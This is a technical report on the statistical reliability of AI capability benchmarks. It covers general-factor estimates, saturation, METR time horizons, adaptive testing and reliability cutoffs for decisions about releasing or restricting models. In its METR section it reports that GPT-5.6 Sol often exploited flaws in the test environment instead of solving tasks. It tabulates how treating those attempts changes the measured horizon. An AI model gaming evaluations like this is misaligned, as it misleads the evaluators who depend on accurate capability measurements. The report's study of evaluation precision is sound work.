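Haznitrama and colleagues also adapted three neuropsychological tests for language models. Across ten models, the combined results correlated at 0.86 with average performance on eleven standard benchmarks. But scores on one of the tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated with that average at only 0.09. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a reliable score from mostly text-based benchmarks also reflects visual reasoning ability.

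### How much of the factor is model size

The dominant factor that Kearns found in 19 BBH tasks explained 72% of the common variance. Parameter count explained 47% of the variance in models' scores on that factor. Size is more weakly related to general scores in other data. In the sample of 591 models, the correlation was 0.54, or 29% of the variance. Hardy and colleagues estimate that size alone predicts about a quarter of the variance in leaderboard scores once benchmark difficulty is set aside.

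Kearns tested how much the tasks have in common apart from model size by predicting each task's scores from parameter count and correlating the residuals. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. If these are treated as ordinary correlations, standardized Cronbach's alpha for a sum of the 19 tasks falls only from 0.97 to 0.95. Models of the same size therefore still differ in consistent ways, so size cannot fully explain the high reliability of BBH scores. However, alpha counts narrower factors as real variance, and Kearns found signs of at least five factors in these tasks.

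When Kearns transformed the scores and let model size influence ability, two factors with 41% and 36% of the communal variance replaced the dominant factor. A version with the same transformation but no size variable produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the transformation, which resembles Federiakin's logits, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Both new factors correlate with model size, so the split does not separate ability from size either.

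Larger models are better at most tasks, so a good measure of general ability should correlate with size. But this sample runs from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters, so it contains large differences in ability that are easy to measure. The resulting reliability is a poor guide to how well the same benchmarks separate models of similar size.

### Copies of the same base models

Leaderboard samples are smaller than they look, because many entries are modified copies of the same base models. Suppose N models form equal groups of m, and the scores of any two models in the same group correlate at r. For estimating the correlations between benchmarks, the sample is worth roughly

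N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r²)

independent models. Hardy and colleagues sort 4,281 models into 119 combinations of architecture and generation, an average of 36 models each. If models in the same group were near-copies that correlated at 0.9, the whole sample would be worth only about 150 independent models.

The real loss is probably much smaller. In the variance shares above, architecture and generation account for only about 15% of the lasting differences between models, because one architecture can include both tiny and very large models. A correlation of 0.15 would leave the equivalent of about 2,400 independent models. The actual number may be lower, because group sizes are very unequal and the most popular base models have far more copies than average.

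A sample of 150 independent models would be enough to establish a strong general factor, because a correlation of 0.73 would then have a standard error of about 0.04. Ilić and Gignac's results also changed little when they analysed 2,415, 1,599 or 591 models, so the factor does not seem to depend on counting copies of the same model.

The smallest sample may still contain related models, because names are only a rough guide to ancestry. Two copies of one base model can have very different names, in which case the filter keeps both. The filter also discards one of any two models that have the same parameter count and names of 20 characters or fewer, even if they are unrelated, because such names can never be more than 20 edits apart. The median model in the final sample had 7.24 billion parameters, about the size of Mistral 7B, a popular base model. Many of the 591 models may therefore be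 descendants of Mistral 7B.

The estimated precision of individual scores is more vulnerable to this problem than the evidence for the factor, because it depends on the small, uncertain residual variances of a few benchmarks such as BBH.

### Loadings that differ between model families

The studies above fit a single set of loadings to all their models, which assumes that each benchmark reflects general ability equally well in every model family. If this assumption is wrong, scores from different families are not strictly comparable.

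Three benchmarks might each have a loading of 0.8 for every model family except one, for which the third benchmark's loading is only 0.4. A model from that family with an ability of 2 should score 1.6, 1.6 and 0.8 in standardized units, while an equally able model from any other family should score 1.6 on all three. If an analyst uses loadings of 0.8 for both models, the expected factor scores are 1.40 for the first model and 1.68 for the second. At an ability of −2, the error reverses and favours the unusual family.

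The 0.28 difference is smaller than the standard error of one score, 0.40, but it affects every strong model in the family in the same direction. Testing more models or asking more questions of the same kind will therefore not remove it, and a reliability coefficient for the whole sample does not reveal it.

A related problem arises when a model family does better on one benchmark than its general ability predicts, at every level of ability. Hardy and colleagues report large differences of this kind between types of tuning. Models that use a chat template, a fixed layout for conversations, scored 1.82 units higher on the skill specific to IFEval and 1.03 units lower on the skill specific to MuSR. Such differences raise or lower a model's score when benchmarks are averaged with equal weights.

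BBH is less vulnerable, as none of the types of tuning that Hardy and colleagues examined changed its specific factor by more than 0.17 units. That is reassuring for Federiakin's factor scores, which give BBH the most weight. MMLU-Pro has the second most weight, and its specific factor rises by 0.52 units for each tenfold increase in parameters. Factor scores that rely on it may therefore slightly overstate the general ability of large models by rewarding their knowledge.

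These results concern average differences between kinds of models, not differences in loadings. To test the loadings, analysts would need to fit the factor model separately to, for example, Llama and Qwen derivatives and check whether one set of loadings fits both. Copies would be a bigger problem in this test, because each family would need enough distinct models.

### Why the estimates differ

In the table, "calculated" marks values derived from a study's published figures.

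| Study | Models | Tests | Score | Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federiakin, version 2 | 1,543 | 6 benchmarks | Sum of logits | Omega | 0.58 raw, 0.79 corrected |
| Federiakin, version 2 | 1,543 | 6 benchmarks | Weighted factor score | Factor-score reliability, calculated | 0.98 raw, 0.96 corrected |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests from 4 benchmarks | Sum | Hierarchical omega | 0.94 published, 0.87 calculated |
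| Hardy and colleagues | over 4,000 | Small question sets from 6 benchmarks | General-factor score | Reliability on test data | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Hardy and colleagues | 4,281 | 6 benchmarks | Average | Generalizability coefficient, calculated | 0.85 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 BBH tasks | Sum | Alpha, calculated | 0.97, or 0.95 with size removed |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Sum | Omega, calculated | 0.97 |

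The two lowest values are outliers that result from adding logits with very different spreads. Much of the remaining variation comes from how each coefficient treats narrower skills. Alpha for the BBH tasks counts variance from any skill shared by several tasks as real variance, and omega for the ten benchmarks assumes that there are no such skills. Both are 0.97. Estimates that separate general ability from narrower skills and do not rely mainly on one or two tests are between 0.82 and 0.87.

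Federiakin's factor scores are the exception, with reliabilities of 0.96 and 0.98. They also exclude narrower skills, but they get nearly all of their precision from BBH and MMLU-Pro. A reader who accepts those two benchmarks as good measures of general ability can use a standard error of 0.15 to 0.19, but should expect about 0.36 to 0.42 if the score is meant to reflect a wider range of tests more evenly.

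## Precision for the strongest models

The coefficients above are averages over hundreds or thousands of models, most of them small. Decisions about whether to release or restrict a model usually concern a handful of the strongest, and the averages are a poor guide to how well a test measures them. Leading models differ less from one another than models in general, and many benchmark questions are so easy for them that the results don't distinguish between them.

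### A narrower range of ability

Suppose a set of benchmarks has a reliability of 0.94 across a full leaderboard. If the unadjusted scores have a variance of 1, errors account for 0.06 of it. Now take a group of models whose scores are half as spread out. Their scores have a variance of only 0.25, but the error variance is still 0.06:

reliability within the group = 1 − (0.06 ÷ 0.25) = 0.76

If the scores have a third of the full spread, their variance is 0.111 and the reliability is 1 − (0.06 ÷ 0.111), or 0.46.

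This calculation uses the spread of scores because an analyst can observe it. Scores contain error, so the true abilities in these groups are even closer together than the scores. If the true abilities were half as spread out, their variance would be 0.94 ÷ 4 = 0.235, and the reliability would be 0.235 ÷ (0.235 + 0.06), or 0.80.

| Spread compared with the full leaderboard | Reliability if this is the spread of scores | Reliability if this is the spread of true abilities | Standard error of measurement |
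|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Half | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| A third | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

If abilities follow a bell curve, the top 30% of models have about half the spread of the whole population, and the top 2% have about a third.

The last column, which is in standard deviations of the full leaderboard's scores, doesn't change. Two leading models whose scores differ by half a standard deviation are equally hard to tell apart whether or not thousands of weaker models are included. Reliability falls because fewer pairs in the smaller group have scores that differ enough to separate them.

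At a reliability of 0.85, which is typical of the estimates for equally weighted leaderboard scores, errors alone would give identical models a spread of √0.15, or 0.39, of the standard deviation across all models. If the leading models' scores have only a third of that standard deviation, the data are consistent with no real differences among them.

### Saturation

So far we have treated the error as the same for every model. This follows from using a linear factor model, which assumes that a benchmark score rises by the same amount for every unit of ability. On a benchmark with a mean of 70% and a loading of 12 points, it predicts a score of 106% for a model with an ability of 3. Real scores level off before 100%, and beyond that point stronger models score almost the same as weaker ones.

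A saturated benchmark can stay in use for years. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a test of offensive output. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, yet safety researchers still used it widely after 2024.

Item response theory gives each model its own standard error. In the Rasch model, the gap between a language model's ability and a question's difficulty equals the log-odds, or logit, of a correct answer, so ability is measured in logits. At a gap of 3 logits, the odds of a correct answer are about 20 to 1, and at 5 logits about 148 to 1.

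A question provides the most information when the outcome is hardest to predict:

test information = sum over all questions of p × (1 − p)

standard error = 1 ÷ √(test information)

If questions differ in discrimination, each term is also multiplied by the square of the question's discrimination. To turn the result into a reliability at one level of ability, Stanford AIMS Lab uses

conditional reliability = 1 − 1 ÷ (test information × variance of ability)

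The table applies these formulas to 200 equally hard questions, for a population whose abilities have a standard deviation of 1 logit.

| Model's ability | Chance of a correct answer | Expected wrong answers | Test information | Standard error (logits) | Conditional reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the difficulty | 50% | 100 | 50 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 3 logits above it | 95.3% | 9.5 | 9.0 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
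| 5 logits above it | 99.3% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

(The conditional reliability formula is an approximation that works well when errors are small. Dividing real variance by real plus error variance gives 0.98, 0.90 and 0.57.)

The estimate for the strongest model depends on one or two mistakes. A second wrong answer lowers its estimated ability by 0.70 logits, while one more mistake lowers the matched model's by only 0.02. About a quarter of the time, the strongest model gets all 200 questions right, and then the Rasch model gives no finite estimate, only a lower limit. Reducing the strongest model's standard error to 0.14 would take about 7,500 questions this easy.

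Federiakin converted percentages into logits before running a factor analysis on version 2 of the leaderboard. This removes the ceiling at 100%, but scores near 100% remain imprecise. The logit of an accuracy of 99.3% on 200 questions has a sampling error of 0.87, yet the factor model treats it as no less precise than the logit of 50%.

The overall reliability coefficient barely falls when a few of the strongest models are measured imprecisely. Suppose 990 of 1,000 models have abilities that match the difficulty of the questions, and the other 10 are 5 logits above it. The standard error for those 10 is six times that of the others. But if the standard deviation of ability is 1 logit, the average error variance is 0.027 and the overall reliability is 0.97, compared with 0.98 if every model matched the questions.

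### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Its makers filtered out questions that models could reliably answer at the time. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, a Stanford course project by Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, analysed the answers of 29 language models to 428 of the text-only multiple-choice questions. Test information was highest at an ability of −0.35 and fell substantially above 0, where the strongest models were. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest estimated ability.

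The direction of this result is plausible, but its details deserve little weight. Sharma and colleagues estimated two properties of every question from 29 answers. Only about three of the models were above −0.26, so the data provide little information about the top of the scale. The statistical model also doesn't account for guessing. Average accuracy was 17%, what blind guessing would achieve on questions with six options, so lucky answers may have affected the estimates considerably.

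The analysis also left out 85 questions that none of the 29 models answered correctly. Those questions could not help compare these models, but they are the most likely to separate stronger ones. The full benchmark may therefore distinguish stronger models better than the fall in information suggests.

Sharma and colleagues also report a hierarchical omega of 0.998. Their formula has no term for narrower factors, and with 428 questions it gives a value near 1 almost regardless of the data. If every question loaded at only 0.3, the formula would still give 0.98. The coefficient is therefore not evidence that scores are precise among the leading models.

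### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports how long a task a model can complete. It times human experts on a set of tasks and then finds the task length at which it expects the model to succeed half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. As METR (2026) explains in a note on its statistical assumptions, the calculation fits a curve of this form to each model's results:

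chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ln horizon − ln task time)))

Estimating a time horizon closely resembles item response theory. The logarithm of the horizon takes the place of ability, and the logarithm of the time humans need for a task takes the place of difficulty, so a time horizon is an ability estimate.

METR sets the difficulty of each task in advance from how long humans take, and fits each model separately. A model's time horizon therefore does not change when other models are added to the comparison, and it is not pulled towards their average. It is not a factor score, because METR does not derive it from correlations between tests. The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon measures ability in those fields rather than what many different kinds of test have in common.

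In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has included the model since 8 May 2026, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

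The top of that interval is 6.5 times the bottom. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons on METR's original chart doubled every four months. At that pace, the interval covers about eleven months of progress. It also extends further above 16 hours (a factor of 3.4) than below (a factor of 1.9). None of the roughly 230 tasks was longer than 30 hours, so METR could not directly test whether the model would fail at 40-hour tasks.

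METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and the model's attempts. The intervals account for luck in the choice of tasks, which METR considers the main source of uncertainty, but not for the effects of the analyst's other decisions. Those decisions matter most for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on all the tasks and about 7 hours on the private ones alone. Succeeding at every task shorter than 15 minutes would have lowered its estimated horizon on all the tasks from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and because there are so few long tasks to constrain it, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

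Scoring rules can matter even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited flaws in the test environment instead of solving the task.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

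METR does not regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement. They span a far wider range than the standard method's interval, so a reader who saw only that interval would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

Human completion times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for this uncertainty widens the intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. This would barely affect comparisons between models, though it could change whether a model is judged to have passed a fixed number of hours.

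Equal multiples of time also do not represent equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, allowing a curved relationship between human time and difficulty. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

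### Harder questions

The direct remedy for saturation is to write harder questions. In the 200-question example, replacing the questions with 200 that are 5 logits harder would cut the strongest model's standard error from 0.87 to 0.14.

A hard question measures strong models precisely only if it also separates stronger models from weaker ones. In the Humanity's Last Exam data, the engineering questions were the hardest but had the lowest median discrimination, 0.77, compared with 2.63 for computer science. A question's information is at most a quarter of its squared discrimination, so the maximum is 0.15 for the typical engineering question and 1.7, about twelve times as much, for the typical computer science question.

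METR tried this remedy in January 2026, when it announced that it had enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It reported significantly tighter intervals for recent models. If the long tasks supplied all the information about a leading model, having 2.2 times as many would shrink its standard error by about a third. But by March, METR described the results as increasingly sensitive to analysis choices because the tasks were saturating. It published another update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, this update added tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones.

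Very hard questions are also difficult to calibrate. If no model can solve a question, researchers using item response theory can tell only that its difficulty is above the models' abilities. METR avoids this problem by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, which can be known before any model completes it. These lengths are noisy, though. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks that no person has completed, researchers estimate the length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four.

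### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers, so a strong model soon stops receiving easy questions. This invented example uses a pool of 1,000 questions with difficulties spread evenly from −5 to +5 logits. The table gives the standard error for a model within that range and for one beyond it. The middle column assumes that the test has already found the model's approximate ability.

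| Model's ability | 200 random questions | 200 best-matched questions | All 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 logits | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 7 logits | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

For the model at 7 logits, choosing the questions well halves the standard error and gives almost as much precision as using the whole pool, which is the most any selection can achieve. Even 1,000 questions leave a larger error for this model than 200 well-chosen ones do for the model at 3 logits. Adaptive testing makes the best use of existing hard questions, but measuring the strongest models precisely still requires writing enough of them.

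*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain from choosing questions adaptively, using 192 language models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. On several of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, ten adaptively chosen questions would be about as accurate as 15 to 23 random ones. Model rankings based on the adaptively chosen questions correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks.

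Those figures measure how well a short test reproduces the results of a long one, so they would be just as good if the long test were imprecise for the leading models. The benchmarks also measured safety-related behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, so the gain for capability tests could differ.

Researchers have already applied related methods to capability benchmarks. Hofmann and colleagues introduced Fluid Benchmarking in 2025, which Rivera and colleagues describe as choosing the most informative next question based on a model's answers so far. Rivera and colleagues also cite work by Kipnis and colleagues that cut six capability benchmarks from a combined 28,632 questions to less than 3% of that number. A short fixed test like this takes little compute, but because it uses the same questions for every model, it measures the weakest and strongest models somewhat less precisely than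 an adaptive test would.

### Linking old and new tests

When a harder test replaces a saturated one, scores on the two are not comparable. For instance, the two versions of the Hugging Face leaderboard had no benchmark in common. Including some of the old questions in the new test solves this. Under the Rasch model, a shared question should have the same difficulty on both scales apart from a constant shift, so the average difference in difficulty across the shared questions gives the shift needed to convert between the scales.

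| Shared question | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | −0.9 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

The average shift is 3.0 logits, so a model with an ability of 0.5 on the new test has an ability of 3.5 on the old scale. The shifts have a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives the conversion a standard error of about 0.06 (0.1 ÷ √3). That error is the same for every model that took the new test, so it affects comparisons with older models but cancels in comparisons between two new ones.

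If questions shared by the old and new tests have leaked into training data, they would appear easier on the new test than they really are, and converting scores between the tests would overstate the new models' progress.

Linking lets an analyst combine a model's results from several tests, but it gives no new information about a model that has taken only one. The tests don't need to have questions in common if enough models have taken more than one of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, uses overlapping results to place about 40 benchmarks on one scale.

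*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used Anthropic's own version of the ECI to predict METR's results. The logarithm of the 50% time horizon followed the index very closely, with an R² above 0.99, and the predicted horizon for Mythos Preview was 40 hours. That is within METR's interval but longer than any task METR had used, so the prediction relies on the relationship continuing beyond the data. R², like reliability, also depends on the range of scores among the models, so it would be lower among leading models alone.

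### The error that these remedies leave

The standard errors in logits leave out models' lasting strengths and weaknesses on particular benchmarks, which also count as error in a general score. Suppose these have a standard deviation of 0.8 logits and are independent across benchmarks. For the strongest model in the earlier example, the two kinds of error combine as follows.

| Test | Error from questions | Benchmark-specific error | Total standard error |
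|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 5 logits too easy, from one benchmark | 0.87 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| 200 matched questions from one benchmark | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 2,000 matched questions from one benchmark | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 200 matched questions from four benchmarks | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Harder questions remove most of the damage from saturation, but combining different benchmarks is the only remedy discussed here that reduces benchmark-specific error. Adaptive selection within one benchmark could even increase this error if the most informative questions all came from a few topics and the designers did not require a fixed mix of topics. Linking helps reduce it by putting results from different benchmarks on a common scale, but sharing a few questions between two versions of one benchmark does not.

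Time horizons also contain benchmark-specific error. METR has found that horizons in other fields grow at similar rates but differ in absolute length, so more long programming tasks would narrow the interval for Mythos Preview but reveal little about its other abilities. The November update includes tasks that depend on judgement, which provide a different kind of evidence. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

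## How precise a score must be for a consequential decision

How much error a score can contain depends on what people use it for. Federiakin accepts this for human tests, noting that one developed for research may be unsuitable in a clinic. Spelled out, the argument against using leaderboard scores for high-stakes decisions has four premises:

1. A high-stakes decision concerns one particular model.
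2. The decision depends on whether the model's score is above a cutoff, or above another model's score.
3. If the model is close to the cutoff, or to the other model, measurement error can make the decision wrong.
4. The available general-capability scores contain too much error to keep wrong decisions acceptably rare.

If all four claims are true, nobody should make a consequential decision on a general-capability score alone. Each claim has exceptions, and nobody can judge the last one without saying which mistakes are acceptable and how often.

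### Decisions about one model

Some important questions concern groups of models, such as whether openly available models are catching up with the rest. Errors in individual scores largely cancel in a group average. If each score has a standard error of 0.46 and the errors are independent, the average of 50 models has a standard error of 0.07 (0.46 ÷ √50). Related models share some errors, so the real figure would be higher. A decision about a single model is still subject to the full standard error of 0.46.

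It is less certain that such a decision depends on a cutoff, because evaluators usually have other evidence too. Under the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a professional code for people who develop and use tests, scores need to be more precise when a decision is hard to reverse. They can be less precise when other information will corroborate the decision or when someone can easily correct a mistake. The code is published by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education, and the 2014 edition is free to download from their *Open Access files*.

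A score might be precise enough for a developer to release a model on its own servers but too imprecise for it to publish the model's parameters for anyone to download, because the developer can withdraw only the first kind of release.

If a high score triggers further testing, the further tests will catch harmless models that scored too high, but dangerous models that scored too low will not be tested further. The cutoff for further testing should therefore be well below the level that causes concern.

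Judging a model against a fixed cutoff also requires a more precise score than comparing two models does. Errors that affect every model equally, such as an error in linking a new test to an old one, cancel in a comparison but can push both models over a cutoff. AERA, APA and NCME therefore distinguish between errors in relative and in absolute interpretations of scores. Standard errors calculated from reliability include only the relative kind, so they understate the uncertainty about whether a model has passed a fixed cutoff.

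### How many models end up on the wrong side

Suppose that abilities and errors both follow bell curves, and that the cutoff is the median, so half the models are truly above it. The share of models that the scores put on the wrong side is

share misclassified = arccos(√ρ) ÷ π

where ρ is the reliability. To see why, plot each model as a point, with its ability on one axis and its error on the other, and scale both to the same spread. The cloud of points is then round. One line through the centre separates high abilities from low ones, and another separates high scores from low ones. The lines cross at an angle whose cosine is √ρ, and the misclassified models lie in the two wedges between them. Together the wedges take up twice that angle out of a full turn of 2π, which gives the formula.

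Baker derives the same result in the October 2026 paper on low reliability, and also considers a cutoff that only the top 5% truly exceed. The table shows both, and how often two equally reliable tests of the same ability would disagree about whether a model is above the median.

| Reliability | On the wrong side of the median | True top 5% who score in the top 5% | Two tests disagree about the median |
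|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 22% | 45% | 30% |
| 0.79 | 15% | 62% | 21% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 74% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 82% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 3% | 92% | 5% |

Finding the most capable models is harder than splitting the group in half. Baker treats the share of the true top 5% that a test finds as statistical power, which researchers usually require to be at least 80%, and concludes from a chart that reliability should be at least 0.9. Solving the formula numerically shows that a test with a reliability of 0.90 finds only 74% of the top 5%, and that finding 80% requires a reliability of about 0.94. The 80% convention comes from another kind of problem, and one in five of the most capable models could be far too many to miss if those models are dangerous.

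The overall error rate can make a test look better than it is. At a reliability of 0.79, scores miss 38% of the models that truly belong in the top 5% and wrongly include an equal number of others. The scores therefore misclassify only 3.8% of all models, compared with 15% when the cutoff is the median, but placing no models in the top group would misclassify only 5%.

Baker's measure of the overall effect of misclassification has a similar weakness. It compares each test-taker's true percentile with the average percentile they would get over many repetitions of the test. At a reliability of 0.79, the average gap is 1.9 percentile points. The gap is this small because averaging cancels most of the error, whereas a decision about a model usually relies on a single set of results.

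We can directly measure how often two tests disagree, but not the first two error rates, because nobody can observe true abilities. If two separate sets of benchmarks each have a reliability of 0.79 and measure the same ability, they should put about 21% of models on opposite sides of the median. Much more disagreement would suggest that the sets are less reliable or measure different abilities. AERA, APA and NCME ask for an estimate of this kind whenever people use a test to classify test-takers.

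### Distance from the cutoff

The rates above are averages over all models. For a single model, the risk depends on how many standard errors separate its score from the cutoff. If its factor score is 0.3 standard deviations below the cutoff and the standard error is 0.46, it is 0.65 standard errors below, and there is a 26% chance that its true ability is above the cutoff.

| Standard error | Chance of being above, score 0.3 below | Chance of being above, score 1.0 below | Distance at which the chance is 1% |
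|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 32% | 6% | 1.51 |
| 0.46 | 26% | 1.5% | 1.07 |
| 0.32 | 17% | 0.1% | 0.74 |
| 0.19 | 6% | almost 0 | 0.44 |

The first two standard errors follow from Federiakin's published reliabilities, and 0.32 corresponds to a reliability of 0.90. The last is the recalculated value for the corrected leaderboard's weighted factor scores, which depend mainly on BBH and MMLU-Pro. A score that reflects a wider range of tests has a standard error of 0.36 to 0.42, so a model 0.3 below the cutoff has a 20% to 24% chance of being above it.

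A score with modest reliability can settle most cases if the cutoff is high. With a cutoff at the top 5% and a reliability of 0.79, about 74% of models score so far below the cutoff that each has less than a 1% chance of truly being above it. Even at a reliability of 0.58, this is true of 57%. Evaluators could clear those models and spend their time on the others.

Most misclassified models are close to the cutoff. At a reliability of 0.79 and a cutoff at the median, their true abilities are on average 0.29 standard deviations from the cutoff, compared with 0.80 for all models. If the harm a model could do rises gradually with its ability, misjudging a borderline model makes little difference. But a legal category imposes the same duties on every model above the cutoff and none on those below it, so a small error can have a large effect on a developer.

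A cutoff intended to catch the most capable models will often be close to the scores of the leading models, so the borderline cases may be the ones that matter most. Saturated benchmarks also measure these models worst, so an average standard error would understate the risk of misclassifying them. AERA, APA and NCME tell test developers to report the standard error near each cutoff. NCME's *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for the testing profession, stresses that developers should report error in the units of the scores used to make decisions.

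### Recommended reliability levels

The best-known recommendations come from *Psychometric Theory*, a textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally. When important decisions depend on individual scores, Nunnally considered a reliability of 0.90 the minimum and 0.95 the desirable standard. In *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, Lance, Butts and Michels (2006) found this advice in all three editions of the book, including the 1994 edition that Nunnally wrote with Ira Bernstein.

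Nunnally's reason was that even at a reliability of 0.90, the standard error of measurement is almost a third of the standard deviation of the scores. This is correct (√0.10 is 0.32), but it does not show that a third is too much, or that 0.95 is good enough. Both 0.90 and 0.95 are one expert's judgement, which later became a convention. The reliability Nunnally recommended for the early stages of research was also a judgement, and it rose from 0.50 or 0.60 in 1967 to 0.70 in 1978.

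Many researchers cite Nunnally for a general minimum reliability of 0.70, which Federiakin's 0.789 would pass. Lance and colleagues found 40 articles in eleven journals from 2000 to 2004 that cited Nunnally's book for this cutoff. Only four concerned early research or the development of a new scale, the situations for which Nunnally had suggested 0.70. For basic research, Nunnally recommended 0.80.

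Ferrando and Lorenzo-Seva, psychometricians who develop factor-analysis software, have proposed criteria specifically for factor scores. For assessing individuals, they recommend a correlation of at least 0.90 between the factor score and the factor. Reliability is the square of that correlation, so they require a reliability of only 0.81, which is below Nunnally's minimum. These criteria are also rules of thumb.

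The 2014 *Standards* set no minimum precision for scores and leave the acceptable level to professional judgement. They also state that calling a test "reliable" is rarely enough without further detail. A committee is now revising them (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024).

In *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited and Practical Recommendations*, Sijtsma and van der Ark (2015) call it "misguided" to advise that a test measures individuals precisely once its reliability exceeds 0.80 or 0.90. They argue that reliability is a property of a group, and that researchers need the standard error of measurement to know how precise an individual's score is.

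A leaderboard could reach a fixed minimum reliability just by adding weak models. If the new entries widened the spread of abilities by 55%, reliability would rise from 0.79 to 0.90 without any existing score becoming more precise.

A more useful requirement would start from the decision. Someone would choose how far below the cutoff a model must score to be cleared, and the largest acceptable chance that such a model is really above it. The required standard error follows from these two choices, and so does the reliability if the spread of abilities stays the same:

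required standard error = distance ÷ z

required reliability = 1 − (distance ÷ z)²

Here z is 1.64 for a 5% chance and 2.33 for a 1% chance.

| Distance from the cutoff | Reliability needed for a 5% chance | Reliability needed for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

Nunnally's reliability standards of 0.90 and 0.95 are about right for a model half a standard deviation from the cutoff. They are stricter than necessary for a model a full standard deviation away and too lenient for one 0.3 standard deviations away.

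Available scores therefore contain too much error for some decisions but not for others. If a 5% chance of misclassifying a model is acceptable, Federiakin's higher published reliability is enough for models at least 0.75 standard deviations below the cutoff. A broad score with a reliability of 0.82 to 0.87 is enough at 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and the recalculated factor score is enough at about 0.3. None of them keeps the chance of error to 5% for a model 0.1 standard deviations below the cutoff.

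### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far, the error rates have counted both kinds of mistake equally. But failing to restrict a dangerous model could do far more harm than restricting a harmless one. Let p be the chance that a model is above the cutoff. Restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a needless restriction, and leaving it unrestricted has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Restriction is the cheaper choice if

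p > cost of a needless restriction ÷ (cost of a needless restriction + cost of a miss)

If failing to restrict a model above the cutoff is as bad as restricting one below it, the evaluator should restrict any model that is more likely than not to be above the cutoff. If a miss is nine times as bad, the evaluator should restrict any model with more than a 10% chance of being above it. A model has a 10% chance when its score is 1.28 standard errors below the cutoff, so the evaluator should lower the working cutoff by that amount.

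In the following example, half of all models are truly above the original cutoff, and a miss is nine times as bad as a needless restriction.

| Reliability | Standard error | Reduction in the cutoff | Share of models restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 86% |
| 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 75% |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 67% |
| 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 60% |

An evaluator can still make cautious decisions with an imprecise score, but will restrict many more harmless models. At a reliability of 0.58, the rule restricts 86% of models when only 50% are above the cutoff. More precise testing would mainly benefit the developers of harmless models, who would face fewer needless restrictions. If needless restrictions were the worse mistake, the evaluator would raise the working cutoff instead of lowering it.

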